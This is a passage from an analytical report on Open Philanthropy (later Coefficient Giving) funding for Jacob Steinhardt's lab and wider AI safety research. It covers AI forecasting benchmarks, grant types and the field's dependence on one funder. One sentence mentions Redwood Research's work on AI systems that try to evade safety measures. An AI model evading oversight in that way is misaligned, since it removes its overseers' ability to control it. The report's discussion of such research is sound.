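Steinhardt's group had meanwhile begun to study whether AI could make the forecasts itself. In 2022 the group released Autocast, a collection of questions from forecasting contests, on which AI systems did much worse than people. Steinhardt noted that AI systems had also done badly on the MATH benchmark a year earlier.

Two years later the gap was much smaller. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, summarised relevant articles and argued for and against each outcome before giving a probability. It made six forecasts for each question and combined them. The researchers trained one of its models, a version of GPT-4, on explanations that had led to better predictions than the human crowd's, chosen from tens of thousands of forecasts by Anthropic's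 Claude 2.1 and a newer version of GPT-4. They dropped forecasts that were too far from the crowd's, because a bold guess that happened to be right could teach the model to be overconfident.

On 914 test questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. GPT-4 without news or special training scored 0.208, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Most of the improvement came from the news and the training. The system did worst when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the models to hedge.

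The system beat the crowd on the 22% of forecasts where the crowd was unsure, the question had opened fairly recently and there were at least five relevant articles. Its Brier score on these was 0.240, against the crowd's 0.247 (lower is better). The margin is small, but the researchers chose the conditions using a separate set of questions, which makes the result more credible. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave slightly better forecasts than the crowd's alone.

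### ForecastBench

That study tested models on questions that had already been resolved. The questions came from after the models' training data ended, but newer models would have been trained on the outcomes and could recall them instead of forecasting. The same problem can arise if the stated end date of the training data is wrong or if later training adds newer facts.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by asking only about things that haven't happened yet. Its software collects new questions every night and releases 1,000 of them every two weeks. Teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts, then wait for the outcomes. About half the sources are prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The rest are databases, which the software uses to generate questions such as whether there will be more protests in Niger next month.

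Open Philanthropy's $100,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute's work with Steinhardt's lab almost certainly went towards ForecastBench. Steinhardt is not an author of the ForecastBench paper, but three of its seven authors had written the earlier paper with him. Karger and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a grant that would keep the benchmark running until at least mid-2027, but don't give the amount. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $10,080,000 in general support, so the $100,000 may not have been the benchmark's only funding.

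In the first round, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered samples from the same 200 questions. The median superforecaster forecast scored 0.096 (lower is better), the median public forecast 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. A forecaster who always gave 69% to the correct answer would score 0.096, and one who always gave 65% would score about 0.122. The researchers gave the best models the current crowd forecast on questions from prediction sites. Without it, the best model score was 0.136.

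### AI against human forecasters in 2026

Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably already had. The top system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On an early ranking that uses only database questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

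Good Judgment disagrees. It has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections are good. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024. The latest models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of each set. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

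Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", when discussion is normally part of how they forecast. The objection is only partly right, because about halfway through their nine days they could see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions.

A more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market price on questions from prediction sites, where they can see that price and it is already a good forecast. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, and found none that clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. A high rank on these questions therefore doesn't show that a system has any information beyond the market price.

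Metaculus offers a useful check because people make new forecasts for each of its tournaments. Open Philanthropy gave it $532,400 for tournaments between language models and people, through the same call for proposals that provided the institute's $100,000. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap could easily be chance, although the four best individual forecasters that summer were still human.

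The two competitions have different weaknesses, but both indicate that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) argues that the open problem is how far this extends to less common questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. ForecastBench included an early test of this. Half of its original 1,000 questions were about pairs of events, and language models did especially badly on them.

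## How the grants fit Open Philanthropy's support for university research

Open Philanthropy gave fuller reasons for some earlier grants to Berkeley than for those to Steinhardt's group. In October 2017, it recommended the most similar of these earlier grants, $1,450,016 over four years for Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, two robotics professors. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, it wanted to encourage top researchers to work on AI safety, build a pipeline of younger ones, support technical progress and help the field grow.

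The 2019 grant to Steinhardt probably had much the same aims as the grant to Levine and Dragan. Daniel Dewey investigated both, and both let the professors change topics. They were also almost the same size, at about $362,500 a year for Levine and Dragan and $370,000 a year for Steinhardt. Levine and Dragan planned to start with robots that misbehave because someone specified their objective badly, which is close to the subject of the Steinhardt group's 2022 paper on flawed rewards.

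Levine and Dragan expected to involve four graduate students in their project and spend about a fifth of their own time on it. If Steinhardt's 2019 grant also paid for some of his time, it may have supported about four students instead of the five to seven estimated from student costs alone.

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, to launch CHAI. It expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into the field, and to give those already in it more time for the work. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. Its staff were studying how philanthropists had built other academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centres.

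Russell thought CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, but he didn't plan to announce the center without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide that soon. It also forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

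Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years to expand CHAI's research and student training. The two grants come to $17.5 million, more than three times the Steinhardt group's total.

### Centres, professors, students and open calls

Open Philanthropy used four main forms of support for academic research, which differ mostly in who chooses the topics.

| Form | Example | Amount | Length | Who chooses the topics |
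|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | CHAI renewal, 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | The centre's researchers |
| Named professors | Levine and Dragan, 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 years | The professors |
| Student fellowships | Class of 2022 (11 students) | About $1,840,000 | 5 years | The students |
| Open call | Awards from the 2021 call | $16,604,737 | Up to 2 years each | Applicants, within the funder's research directions |

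Steinhardt's research and compute grants are among Open Philanthropy's grants to named professors. It also recommended $775,000 for Dragan's own lab and $739,866 for Koushik Sen, another Berkeley professor, to develop a software engineering benchmark. Some people received support in more than one form. Dragan and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan were both part of CHAI from the start, and Wellman later received money through the 2021 call.

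Fellowships support students wherever they study. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* lists eleven fellows, four of them at Berkeley. The fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. The Future of Life Institute, another funder of AI safety work, paid half the cost for five of the eleven. The 2019 to 2022 classes, 33 students in all, received about $7.5 million.

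Open Philanthropy doesn't describe anyone in the 2022 class as Steinhardt's student, but it lists no adviser for three of the four at Berkeley. The $5,296,157 doesn't include the fellowship that supported Collin Burns's work on latent knowledge, so the group has benefited from more Open Philanthropy money than the five grants provided. On a page of research topics for fellows, Open Philanthropy also named Steinhardt's lab as a group working on alignment, alongside CHAI and teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

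In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy chose the research directions first and then looked for people to pursue them. Good Ventures lists 24 recipients, nearly all at universities. They include Dan Klein at Berkeley but not Steinhardt. If the list is complete, the average award was about $690,000.

In his part of the call, Steinhardt asked for measurements of problems that could get worse as AI systems became more capable. Anecdotes, thought experiments and theorems would not count. He ranked evidence by how much it helps to predict the future. From least to most useful, the kinds of evidence were an example of a problem, a systematic study of it, a finding on whether it grows with a model's size or data, and a formula for how fast it grows. He also welcomed careful studies that looked for a problem and found nothing.

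Two of Steinhardt's suggestions resemble his own group's work. He asked how errors in a reward affect more capable systems, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published a study of that question about three months later. He also proposed comparing rushed crowd workers with more careful supervisors, and the group's 2025 paper on repairing training examples relied on rushed workers. He presumably wrote about the questions that interested him most, but Open Philanthropy was therefore offering other researchers money to work on his group's questions. This support would not appear in any list of grants to the group. The effect may have been small, since only two of the 24 recipients are listed under his heading, the fewest for any of the four research directions.

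In a second, much bigger call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months in 2025 for work in 21 areas, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Academics could apply for computing costs or for money to start a new lab. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Steinhardt's second compute grant came the month after applications closed and would fit the call in size and purpose, but this is only circumstantial evidence that he applied through it.

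### Larger grants to nonprofits

The 2025 call helped more than triple the funder's spending on technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The money went to more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Steinhardt's compute grant was less than 2% of the 2025 total.

Universities still receive grants from Coefficient Giving. In December 2025, Pascal Poupart at the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton University won a two-year, $412,500 grant to make systems of several AI agents safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026) reports over $800,000 in Coefficient Giving awards to the university's professors.

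Some nonprofits now receive far more. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade safety measures, received $36 million in November 2025, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In July 2026, Resolution, a month-old nonprofit for alignment research, announced a $160 million grant. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

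Of Resolution's grant, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. The unconditional part alone is about twenty times what the Steinhardt group received in all five grants. It is also more than two thirds of Coefficient Giving's technical safety spending in 2025, although Resolution may spend it over several years.

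Berger's letter gives some reasons for this change. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, it mostly paid for training programmes and young research centres because the field was so small. By early 2025, its staff thought a lack of money and skilled people was holding back technical research more than a lack of useful approaches. Starting a new organisation takes a lot of grantmakers' time per dollar at first, but a successful one can absorb much more money later. A professor's lab can't grow in the same way, because one person can supervise only so many students. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives in *Project Tailwind*.

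Academic funding has helped produce some of these founders. Adam Gleave, one of the Berkeley students in the 2022 fellowship class, co-founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In 2025, FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments from funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Transluce, Steinhardt's own nonprofit, hoped to raise $2 million of its $11 million target through Manifund and was seeking the rest from "a variety of sources". Transluce named no large donors in its appeal, so the appeal doesn't show whether Coefficient Giving is one. About 60% of the money would go to expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in its compute budget. Transluce is a contractor for the European Union's AI Office, which probably provides some of its earned revenue. Anthropic and Google DeepMind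 have used its software, though Transluce didn't say in the appeal whether they pay for it.

### Is a university a good place to spend the money?

The main argument for funding professors is still that they train researchers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes supporting doctoral study and researchers moving into the field as among the most effective ways to increase technical talent. Some of the people Coefficient Giving supported later started research organisations.

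A doctorate is no longer the only route into AI safety research. In 2019, the year of Steinhardt's first grant, Open Philanthropy also gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors and is much shorter than a doctorate. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But it accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so many of its alumni might have entered the field anyway. It also needs experienced mentors, and doctoral programmes are one of the main places where researchers get that experience.

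Another argument is that someone outside the AI companies should be able to check their work. Transluce argues that society can't let developers "grade their own homework" and that researchers should publicly build the tools for checking AI. University labs can build such tools too. With Open Philanthropy's support, Percy Liang at Stanford created Cybench, a benchmark that AI companies and government institutes use to test models for cybersecurity risks before release. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it committed $7.5 million to outside research because it believes no single organisation can make very advanced AI safe.

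This is a good argument for outside research, but a weaker one for universities in particular, since a nonprofit can also publish its tools and refuse company money. Professors are freer to disagree with a funder, though, because the university still pays their salaries if a grant ends. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, count disagreement among grantees as an advantage of the early funding. One of their more recent examples is a pair of studies, by two groups Open Philanthropy had funded, that reached opposite conclusions on whether language models make biological attacks easier.

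The main objection to university research is that it is slow. Resolution contrasts research "at academic speed or in small nonprofits" with AI companies, which have more resources and can test ideas faster. It plans to bring many researchers together, give them plenty of compute and pay them well above academic rates. Its grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution believes superintelligent AI could arrive within the next few years. If it is right, a student who starts a doctorate now may finish too late to help, since a doctorate usually takes about five years.

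Resolution has an interest in this argument because it is recruiting from the same pool of researchers. It also expects great research to continue at universities. Students can contribute before they graduate, as Burns did when he wrote his latent knowledge paper.

Lack of compute is the easier problem to solve, and Steinhardt's 2025 grant is an example of how. Resolution plans no large training runs, so much of its work might be possible at a well-funded university. Making academics work faster is harder. Levine and Dragan could promise only a fifth of their time, and most doctoral programmes admit students once a year.

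Another risk is that researchers will leave for AI companies. Berger writes that some people Coefficient Giving tries to hire as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at these companies. Universities have the same problem and usually pay less. Whether a departure is a loss depends on what the funder wanted. Coefficient Giving counts the MATS alumni who work on safety at AI companies as a success, and by that standard Burns's move to OpenAI was also a success. A funder who mainly wanted public research independent of the companies would be less pleased.

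### Dependence on one funder

Both universities and nonprofits depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. In October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures accounted for a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety. It asked new donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI made technical safety research more useful, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of that research. It also reported that many of its top grantees wanted to get less than half of their money from any one source, so it sometimes offers to match other donors' gifts.

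Steinhardt's lab seems less dependent on a single funder than many grantees. The National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences have also supported his work, and other professors have similar options. According to Ohio State, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million or more in 2026 for research on trustworthy AI. Resolution, by contrast, has had only one funder so far, Coefficient Giving.

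Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic shares make this dependence more awkward. According to a November 2026 *New York Times* story quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In early 2025, the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it may or may not be Good Ventures.

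Some critics think such ties affect who gets funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei.

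In the interview with Smith, Berger answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Moskovitz told *The New York Times* that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. It would be odd for him to say this if he mainly wanted to protect the value of the shares, but we can't infer from it how staff decide on particular grants. A funder could also have turned down PauseAI US for other reasons, such as doubts about its strategy.

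A fall in the value of AI companies could also reduce safety funding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI and asks what would happen to safety funding in a crash. One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would matter less after a crash. That may be right if the crash also slowed AI progress. But a student halfway through a doctorate would still need funding, and people would still be using existing AI systems.

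New donors may reduce the dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna without solving this problem. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If they then give through Coefficient Giving, the same staff will still choose the grants. All five Steinhardt grants came before Anthropic went public. By the time his current compute grant ends, around May 2028, much more of the money available to replace it could come from AI companies' shares.
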